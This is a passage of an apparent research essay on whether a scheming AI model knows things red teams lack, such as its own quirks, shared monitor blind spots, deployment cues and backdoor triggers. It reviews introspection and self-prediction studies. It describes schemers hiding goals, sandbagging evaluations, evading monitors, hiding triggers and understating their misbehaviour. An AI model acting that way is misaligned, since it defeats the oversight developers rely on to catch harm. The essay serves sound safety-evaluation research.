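# Private Knowledge a Scheming Model Has That Red Teams Lack

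## Why a red team's missing knowledge matters

A red team tries to find out how a system could fail by acting as its adversary. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a group authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. AI developers adopted the method from computer security, and they often use it to find out what a malicious user could get a model to do. They also sometimes use it to estimate how much harm the model itself could do if it were secretly working against the people who run it. In that case, the testers devise ways for the model to cause harm unnoticed and measure how often those attacks get past the developer's safeguards. The success rate they measure can be too low if the model knows something useful that they do not.

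### The scheming model

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest early account of a model that secretly works against its developers. In training, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that understands this process can aim for the score itself, and Carlsmith calls it a schemer if it does so to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. A schemer must understand its own situation, have goals that extend past the end of the current training task, and believe that scoring well now will serve those goals. In a toy example that Carlsmith borrows, developers train a robot to go to place A, but it wants to go to place B. It goes to A until they can no longer modify it, then goes to B.

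Later definitions of scheming depend less on training. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, treats scheming as covert misalignment, where a system is misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. The annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), which stress-tests AI agents, requires a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberate concealment. To estimate attacks, it is enough to define a scheming model as one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this to keep or gain power.

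The scheming model is a hypothesis that developers use for safety planning, and nobody has shown that one exists. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no case that had arisen naturally. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that training a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understood its situation, using the ordinary methods of the time, would produce a schemer. The evidence is less clear now. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (2026), N8 Programs lists "sparks of scheming" in current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holding back on safety research, but judges them too incoherent, or not insidious enough, to count as real scheming. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its model Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. By August the company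 had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Good behavior in tests of a model's motives is weak evidence of safety, because a schemer would try to look safe in those tests. Developers therefore plan for schemers even when a model behaves well. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic …*, the most important claim in Anthropic's August risk report is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Anthropic reported no sign of covert misalignment, which is reassuring only if covert misalignment would have left a sign.

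The alternative is to assess a model's ability instead of its motives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Balesni and colleagues in which the developer assumes that the AI is misaligned and does not argue from its good intentions. Google DeepMind took a similar approach with its Gemini models. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails tests of those two abilities very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its goals. Red teaming for scheming belongs to this approach and has to produce a number that measures ability.

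### What the red team has to deliver

In such an exercise the safeguard under attack is often a monitor, a model or program that reads another model's actions and flags suspicious ones. An attack succeeds if the harm gets done and the monitor misses it. The testers can have an AI model play the attacker, so they don't have to invent every attack by hand. They can also try elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it knows or can do by prompting it, reading its internal states or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Elicitation lets a red team use the knowledge of the model it is worried about. But a schemer has strong reason to withhold that knowledge, and Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that models can underperform strategically on evaluations they detect.

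The developer wants a conservative bound, meaning an estimate of attack capability that is at least as high as what the model could really achieve. Safety arguments often use such bounds. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has to assume how many requests a day a novice with bad intentions would benefit from having answered. It sets this rate at an upper bound, so that any error makes the risk look larger than it is. A conservative bound is meant to prevent underestimates, though an overestimate may lead a developer to hold back a safe model.

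A red team's result is not automatically a bound of this kind. Write s(a) for the success rate of an attack a, T for the set of attacks the testers could think of, and M for the set of attacks the model could think of. The red team reports the highest success rate in T. The true figure is the highest success rate in M. The report is a conservative bound when

max { s(a) : a ∈ T } ≥ max { s(a) : a ∈ M }

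If T contains every attack in M, the inequality holds automatically. It can also hold when the testers know much less than the model, because only the highest success rate in each set matters. M may contain a thousand attacks that no tester has imagined, but the inequality fails only if one of them succeeds more often than every attack in T.

An attack here means a whole plan, including its timing and wording. If the testers know an idea but only the model knows a detail that makes it work better, the idea and the detail together count as a separate attack that only the model has. Both sides of the comparison must also refer to the same conditions. Kaur stresses that a measured rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling as well as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise counts the attacker's resources and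 information among the conditions that a success rate presupposes.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer will deploy a model only if the model's best attack would succeed less than 35% of the time. All the rates below are invented.

| Attack | Success rate | Known to the red team | Known to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | yes | yes |
| B | 31% | yes | no |
| C, in the harmless case | 24% | no | yes |
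| C, in the harmful case | 46% | no | yes |

The red team reports a 31% success rate, from attack B, and the developer deploys the model. The red team doesn't know about attack C, which is the model's best attack. In the harmless case, C succeeds 24% of the time, so the report is seven points too high, which errs on the side of safety. In the harmful case, C succeeds 46% of the time, so the report is fifteen points too low, and the developer has deployed a model it would otherwise have held back. The red team can't tell the two cases apart from its own results, because they differ only in the success rate of an attack it never ran.

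*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes this gap in image classifiers. It compares a classifier's average loss when each image undergoes the most damaging small change possible with the loss a tester measures using one chosen attack method. The measured loss is lower because the method can miss the most damaging change, and the paper calls the difference the classifier's "obscurity" to that attacker. When the researchers tested published defenses with stronger search methods, one defense's accuracy fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%, and another's fell from 75% to below 10%. For a classifier whose training had included attacks, and which had scored 47%, they could show only that the difference was above zero. Weak attacks had therefore hidden a great deal of vulnerability in some systems and perhaps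 very little in others, and the researchers needed stronger attacks to tell these cases apart.

Uesato and colleagues also point out that any attacker provides a valid lower bound on the true risk, but safety planning needs an upper bound. A red team that finds an attack succeeding 31% of the time has not directly shown whether another attack could succeed 46% of the time. The standard for scheming is less demanding than Uesato and colleagues' in one respect, because the red team only has to find an attack at least as good as the best the model would come up with, rather than the best attack there is.

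Testers have an advantage in meeting that standard because they can practice. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) studied AI attackers that plant misleading text in the material another model reads. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack, and did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. A model trained specifically for the task did better still. This threat is different from scheming, but practice should help a scheming model too, and a deployed model may get little or none. It would have to choose an attack based on what it already knows, and it could choose badly. The highest rate in M may therefore overestimate how well the model would do.

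A red team is also limited by what it can imagine. A security glossary from the University at Albany (2019) calls the red team a "surrogate adversary" and warns of mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary shares the analyst's own perceptions, goals and way of deciding. This error is hard to avoid even when the adversary is human. The list of eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report has a similar limit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the argument that these routes suffice comes down to the company having tried its best to think of routes. More effort helps, but the testers still don't know what they left out.

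### Four kinds of private knowledge, and four tests

Private knowledge is knowledge that would be useful in an attack and that the model has but the red team lacks. There are four main candidates. A model may know its own quirks, such as how it would react to a particular input, better than an outsider who has watched it behave. It may share blind spots with a monitor from its own model family (models with the same developer, the same base model or much of the same training data), and so have some sense of what that monitor will miss. It may see details of the real deployment that the test setup lacked, and could infer from some of them that it is no longer in a test. And it may have learned obscure techniques from its training data that no one on the red team has read about.

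Each of these kinds of knowledge threatens the bound only if it passes four tests, however alarming it can be made to sound.

1. The model must have the knowledge. That it could have learned something is not evidence that it did. The knowledge need not come from training, however. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because the relevant information may simply be in the text it has in front of it.

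2. The model must be able to use the knowledge while acting. A fact that surfaces only when someone asks the right question may never come up in the middle of a long task. Using it also takes skill, and the success rate that belongs in M is the one the model itself would reach, mistakes included.

3. The knowledge must gain the model more than the red team's best attack achieves. The natural comparison, between an attack with the knowledge and the same attack without it, is the wrong one here. In the worked example, a trick that lifts a weak attack from 5% to 25% makes that attack five times as successful and does nothing to a bound of 31%. This is why a strong red team can afford some ignorance, and why evidence that a model knows more than its testers does not settle the matter.

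4. The model must hold the knowledge where testers could not have obtained it. If they could have drawn it out by prompting, fine-tuning or reading the model's internal states, or found it in the published literature, then the attack could have been in T all along, and its absence reflects how hard they looked. The line moves with time and money, so the same piece of knowledge can be private to a model when a small team has a week and open to testers with full access and several months.

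## Can a model forecast its own behavior?

A scheming model could choose its attacks better if it could forecast its own behavior. Suppose it has two plans for the same sabotage, one with twenty easy steps and the other with three steps of a kind it performs erratically. If it knew its own failure rates, it would pick the plan more likely to work, rather than risk choosing one that only looked clever. Forecasting would also help if the plan depended on other copies of the model. A model that could predict how a copy would react to some input might coordinate with it without exchanging a message. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) raises this risk.

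Testers can run a model on any input thousands of times and count what happens, so the model's forecasts of its own behavior matter only for inputs the testers haven't thought of trying. For example, a model might correctly predict that some odd phrasing would disrupt its behavior, while the testers would have no reason to try that phrasing.

Accurate self-prediction is not enough to show that a model has private knowledge. Anyone can predict, for example, that a chatbot will decline to help build a bomb. Researchers look for privileged access, a way for a model to know about itself that is unavailable to an outsider with the same record of its behavior.

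### Predicting a single reply

Binder and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work builds on. They fine-tuned one model, M1, on facts about its own behavior, and a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 predicts its own behavior on new tasks better than M2 does, M1 must be drawing on something besides the training examples, because M2 had those too.

The researchers asked the model hypothetical questions about its own behavior. In some, the model had to suppose it had been given the start of a Wikipedia sentence to complete, and give the second character of its completion. In others, it had to say whether the next number it would write in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers got the correct answers by running the model on the same prompt in a separate conversation. They asked about a property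 of the reply because a model could produce the reply itself by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. They also banned written reasoning, since a model with room to write could produce the completion and read off its second character.

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior on unfamiliar tasks with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, the stronger model, trained on the same facts about Llama and reached 31.8%, about 17 points lower. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% to 36.6%, so the advantage can't come from one model being the better guesser. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point in predicting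 itself.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the model's behavior and checked whether its forecasts changed too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any hypothetical questions. Its forecasts then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about itself, it should have kept predicting its old behavior.

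Binder and colleagues propose that models predict their own behavior by self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of what it would write after "Mount" in a sentence about summits. It would first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then extract the "u" in its later layers. All of this would happen in one forward pass, a single run of the network from its input to the next piece of text. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the failures they found. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. A model writes a long reply over many passes, each depending on the words already chosen, and it probably can't simulate them all in one.

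Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate. Self-prediction training also brought no clear improvement in coordinating with copies, underperforming on purpose or hiding messages in text. These skills are closer to what a schemer would need than spotting a letter.

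Researchers dispute what the positive result means. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself best without introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models and no extra training. They took pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, and separately asked the model which was better. They then checked how closely one model's answers tracked another's probabilities. The match was closer when the two models were more alike, such as models that differ only in their random starting point. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would explain. This shows how similarity can be mistaken for introspection, but it doesn't refute Binder and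 colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which is mainly about models' reports on their internal states, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others. It attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but finds no sign in these experiments that models are aware of their own processing. If self-prediction works because the predictor resembles the model it predicts, a red team could get the same forecasts from a sibling model, and a developer usually has several.

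### Predicting a habit

A schemer choosing between plans would want to know its habits, such as how often it gives way under pressure or breaks a rule when someone pushes it to. It would rarely care about details like the second letter of its next reply. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' knowledge of their own habits and found almost none.

They used nine behavioral evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, caving to a user who disagrees, gaming a scoring rule, lying under pressure and misusing tools. They tested twelve models from six labs, counting three frontier models twice because they ran each with and without reasoning. Each evaluation measures how often a model shows the behavior under a set of conditions. In the caving test, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user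 objects. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions track the measured rates perfectly, and 0 means they carry no information about which conditions are worse.

A low score proves little if there was nothing particular to the model to know. If every model caves more in law than in chemistry, then one that predicts this about itself may only be describing AI models. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behavior belonged to the individual model:

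model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured rates. In a made-up example with r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the other models account for (0.6 / 0.9)², or 44%, of the reliable variation, which leaves 56% that the model might predict from knowledge of itself. The actual remaining share ranged from about 4% for accuracy on exam questions to about 97% for breaking company policy as a customer-service agent. These shares are upper limits, since a model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities, and they depend on which other models are in the comparison.

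The main results, averaged over the evaluations, were as follows.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's real behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | +0.28 |
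| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

The fourth row is the generic-subject control, which asks the same question about a generic subject instead of the model itself. If models had knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, this change should make the predictions worse. It didn't, and the other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behavior better than its own answers did. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers matched the model that gave them only slightly better than they matched the others (+0.27 against +0.25).

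Self-framed and generic questions still did equally well when Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text in the third person. They tested this because a model reading a situation addressed to "you" might imagine itself in it whatever the final question asks, so the generic question could also draw on self-knowledge. Models also made no better use of their own track record than of another model's. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 when predicting the tested models from their measured rates, better than the +0.19 they scored when predicting themselves.

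The test is weakest on the policy-breaking evaluation, where models had the most to know about themselves. The final test had only seven conditions, and the models saw just the opening of a long interaction. The evaluation of demographic bias is a fairer test, with 33 conditions, one exchange each, and a model-specific share of roughly three quarters. Given the exact questions, models scored +0.26 when predicting their own behavior and +0.26 when predicting that of AI agents in general. After allowing for what other models' behavior predicts, a model's answers about itself were still weakly predictive (+0.15, with a 95% interval from +0.05 to +0.26). That could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the model may just have read the questions well in a way that the other models' average didn't capture.

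Asking models about themselves instead of a generic agent did consistently make their forecasts more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

The study did not find that larger models were better at forecasting their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Blandfort and Pawar queried between June and August 2026. Several of them never misbehaved on some of the agent tests, which left nothing to predict. Blandfort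 and Pawar couldn't rule out that these models had recognized the tests.

They also successfully repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% on questions about single replies, but its predictions about its habits barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19 when it worked from a description. They hypothesize that the network computes a property of one reply in the same pass that would produce the reply, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. Under this hypothesis, no single pass contains a habit, because a habit is spread over thousands of situations. Training can then only add memorized facts about the habit, which don't carry over to other habits.

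Another problem is that such training changes the behavior the model is learning to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's trained explanations can stay accurate as its behavior changes if enough of the training answers match what the model currently does. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, about 70% of the answers had to match. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the new behavior nor the old.

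### Explanations, refusals and errors

Between a single letter and a general habit lies the question of what would change a model's mind. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a self-advantage here. They gave 18 models short case descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Another model then had to predict the first model's judgment on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The measure was the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

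gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had reached the same judgment. The models' own explanations did better in all five families tested, by between 1.7 points (Google's Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). Part of this advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, although the Gemma models had an advantage without any such reasoning. The similarity objection also applies, because the substitute explanations always came from a different family, and one from another model in the same family might have done as well as the model's own.

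In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage on a broader version of the task. They built an automated system that finds surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two parameters cut that to 1 in 30. This is close to the sort of quirk a schemer might know about and a red team might not.

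In one study, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, were trained to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. One copy of each learned from about 24,000 examples about itself, and a second copy learned from as many examples about the other model. On well over a thousand new cases per target model, the other model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as either or slightly better.

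Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues (2026) found privileged access with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a planted hint were removed. They are unsure why the results conflict. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behavior before any private signal can add to it. Learning that pattern would take more data when the behaviors are as varied as the ones they tested.

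Models can often predict their own refusals, but this may not show self-knowledge. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then made the request in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the 300 requests ran from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and Gondil did not ask any other model to make the same predictions, so an outsider might have scored nearly as high. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time, where private knowledge would be most useful. The models were often confident in their wrong predictions. GPT-5.2 had given its highest confidence rating in 80% of its errors.

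The evidence on whether models can foresee their own mistakes is also thin. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chance of completing a task, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The tested models' decisions about whether to attempt a task made sense given their estimates, so the bad estimates led to bad decisions. A schemer with this weakness would attempt attacks that fail, which helps the defenders.

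An outsider can often judge a model's errors as well as the model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to predict whether each other's exam answers were right. When the answers were visible, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found some private signal in models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Over all questions, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to get the same questions right, so activity that predicts one model's success also predicts another's. On questions where one model was right and the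 other wrong, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better for factual questions, but had no advantage for mathematics. They think the factual signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular memory.

Models fail most clearly at judging their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had four models write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than other models' guesses about the same sentences. The test is hard because the system applies temperature after the network has done its computation, and the model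 sees the effect only in the words already chosen, so failing it is little evidence about what a model knows of its own computation.

The same paper proposes a strict definition that suits red teaming well. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal state more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Learning that you have a fever from a thermometer would not qualify, because anyone else in the room could learn it the same way.

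### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Models had the largest advantage in predicting their own behavior when the answer depended on one short reply, which a network could plausibly simulate in a single pass. The advantage disappeared for long replies and for habits. Factual recall fits this pattern, since whether a memory is available is determined as the network processes the question. The results on explanations fit less well, because a judgment about a patient is a short reply but its explanation draws on many considerations.

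Training also matters. Binder and colleagues got their result only after training models on tens of thousands of examples, while Song, Mahowald and Hu used no training, so both studies can be right. The untrained case is the more natural one for a schemer, since developers don't normally train models to forecast their own replies. A model might still pick up some of this ability from other training, and the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found needed no special training.

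The choice of outsider may matter most. Binder and colleagues compared each model with a different model that had learned from examples. Blandfort and Pawar's outsiders included the average behavior of a group of models, which is much harder to beat. A strong outsider can also hide a real signal, as Ashuach and colleagues showed for questions on which models agree. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this by testing whether the difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI in general tracked how its behavior differed from the other models'. It didn't in any of the four versions they tried.

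A red team can run the model on the exact input in question, which none of these outsiders could do. Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that anyone who wants to know how a model will respond can try it. So even the 17-point advantage is over an observer with a fixed set of records, and a developer with the model on its own servers can learn more than that observer could.

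### What a schemer might hold back

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a model says about itself, and a schemer would have reason to say less than it knows. Even ordinary models understate how often they misbehave. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of tool misuse, models asked to predict their behavior from a description said they would almost never misbehave, and their predictions were on average 42 percentage points below their real rates. Such a denial doesn't show whether the model has no idea of its rate or knows it exactly.

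Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways around the denial. In one, borrowed from surveys on embarrassing subjects, the model reports only how many items on a list it would do, so it never has to admit to a particular one. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of how often the model would do it. These estimates had zero correlation with real behavior. Asking in slang, and remarking that models do this all the time, got useful answers from only one model. Asking about AI agents in general reduced the denial, but the answers predicted other models' behavior about as well as that of the model answering. Ordinary models therefore seem to be holding back general knowledge about AI assistants, which a red team can get elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

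A model might also use knowledge that it can't report. In their preliminary data, Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked them to predict how a different, named model would score. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21), possibly because reading the questions led it to start working on them. This is weak evidence, because the broader self-advantage on these questions did not hold up in the final test. Still, a model that can't state its failure rate might detect, when given a particular task, that it is about to get it wrong, and questions asked in advance would miss that. Ashuach and colleagues found a factual signal of this kind, which they read directly from the network, so it didn't depend on the model's willingness to answer.

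Positive and negative results therefore deserve different weight. When a model predicts itself better than a good outsider can, it knows at least enough to make those predictions. When it doesn't, it may be ignorant or it may be hiding something, and with a schemer the concern is that it is hiding something. A null result counts for more if researchers trained the model to forecast accurately, because the training would have pushed it to use whatever it knew. Karvonen and colleagues found a null result after such training, though in only two models, both far smaller than the ones developers worry about. Whether a schemer could resist such training is a question about elicitation. Mayne and colleagues also leave open how far their findings would apply to a model trying to obscure its reasoning.

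None of these experiments measured whether forecasting helps a model attack. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o came on questions such as what the second character of a reply would be, and Llama still got more than half of them wrong. No published result comes close to showing that self-knowledge would make a model's best attack better than the red team's.

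## What a model can report about its training and internal states

A model might also know facts about itself that have little to do with predicting a reply, such as that its training left it fond of risky bets or that a certain phrase changes how it behaves. Such facts could be very useful to a schemer. If a phrase made every copy of a model write insecure code, getting other copies to read it would itself be an attack.

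### Habits that no training example named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit and then asked them to describe it. The examples never named the habit, and the models weren't trained to describe themselves, but they could often say what they had learned to do. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the tasks on open models.

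| What the model learned from examples | A typical question afterwards | Answers that fitted the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the gamble over the sure reward | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | What word do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | The same | 68% |

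In the last two tasks, the model plays a game against a user who doesn't know they are playing. The model wins if the user says the chosen word, the model doesn't say it, and the user never works out what it is.

The questions alone don't produce the high scores, although a model could get a question like the first one right by luck. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the internal change from training on lotteries to questions about code, or vice versa, only 10% to 22% of the answers matched the habit.

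The study also suggests a simple explanation for the result. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. If fine-tuning on lotteries amounts to a constant push toward risk, that push would tilt the answer to "risk or safety?" just as it tilts the choice between lotteries, and the model would need no record of its own conduct to answer correctly. The researchers had also trained these strong habits into the models deliberately. When Blandfort and Pawar tested habits that models had picked up in ordinary training, they found almost no self-knowledge.

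A single push can't easily explain the results of an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025). Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call it the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as a condo or a refrigerator. Each person cared about five attributes, with weights that the researchers drew at random and never showed the model. In a separate conversation, the model reported how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its reports correlated with the weights behind its actual choices at 0.54. It could not have guessed these weights from common sense, since the reports of a model without the training correlated with them at only 0.10. The trained model therefore knew something about what training had done, but an outsider who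 can sample its choices can estimate the same weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did to check the reports.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models and examined them partway through training. At an early checkpoint, the preferences revealed by the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

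The difference may lie in where the network stores a preference. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter version, its reports became markedly more accurate. They speculate that the parts of the network that put things into words could then access the information.

A model can therefore act on a habit well before it can state the habit. A schemer in that position couldn't build a plan around the habit, so the knowledge would fail the second of the four tests. Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to assess a report without trusting it. They measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. In 32 models with accurate reports, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. None of these models had a reason to lie, so it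 is unclear whether the measure would expose a model that did.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt, that switches a model to behavior it doesn't otherwise show. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that Betley and colleagues' models normally couldn't name their own triggers. The usual explanation is the "reversal curse," in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A. Betley and colleagues therefore added reversed training examples, in which the model reads a response and writes a prompt that could have led to it. This helped large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. However, the test was fairly generous, because it showed the model a bad response and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in the prompt it wrote.

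Shen and colleagues set a harder test for smaller models. They planted four backdoors in copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a fifth in a Qwen coding model of similar size. The model then read a request with no trigger in it and had to name the trigger that would make it misbehave. The score was the overlap between the guess and the real trigger:

awareness = (words in both the guess and the trigger) / (words in either)

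The models scored at most 0.008 out of a possible 1, even when only the best of five guesses per request counted. Reversed examples made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues allowed 200 guesses for two of the backdoors, and the higher of those two scores was 0.042.

They then turned to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The model proposed a trigger. An automated system attached it to ten requests, ran them through a frozen copy of the same model and counted how often the copy misbehaved. The reward was

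reward = E × (1 + L) / 2

where E is the share of the ten requests on which the proposed trigger worked, and L is a score between 0 and 1 that favors short triggers. An ineffective guess earned nothing, however short it was. At no point did the system use the real trigger.

After this training, the awareness scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the improvement was sudden. For a trigger word that made the model comply with harmful requests, the reward climbed from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. One of the less successful models had a trigger of one character repeated ten times. Its answer was five repetitions, which were enough to trigger the behavior.

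The natural reading is that the model had the knowledge from the start, since it controlled the model's behavior, but couldn't put it into words until the defenders trained it to. A more skeptical reading is that the training was a search. The system tested each guess, and enough guesses will find a trigger without any self-knowledge. The coding model did come up with many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led it to write insecure code.

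One comparison supports the first reading. Shen and colleagues tried to remove the harmful-requests backdoor by retraining the model to behave well when it saw a suspected trigger. When the suspected triggers came from a standard search program, which worked backward from the model's outputs, retraining lowered the attack's success rate only from 79% to 74%. When they came from the model itself, which named them after reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 5%. The model seems to have had an advantage over the search program. Having a second, unpoisoned model guess the triggers would show how large that advantage was.

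On either reading, the trigger was no use to the model as private knowledge. The model couldn't name it before the training, so it couldn't have passed it on to another copy, and after the training the testers knew it too. But Shen and colleagues knew what kind of bad behavior to look for and lacked only the trigger, while a red team worried about scheming may know neither. The models Shen and colleagues tested were also small and had no motive to hide the answer. The reward can only reinforce guesses that the model makes, so a schemer that already knew its trigger could keep it hidden by never proposing it.

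### Reports learned from sibling models

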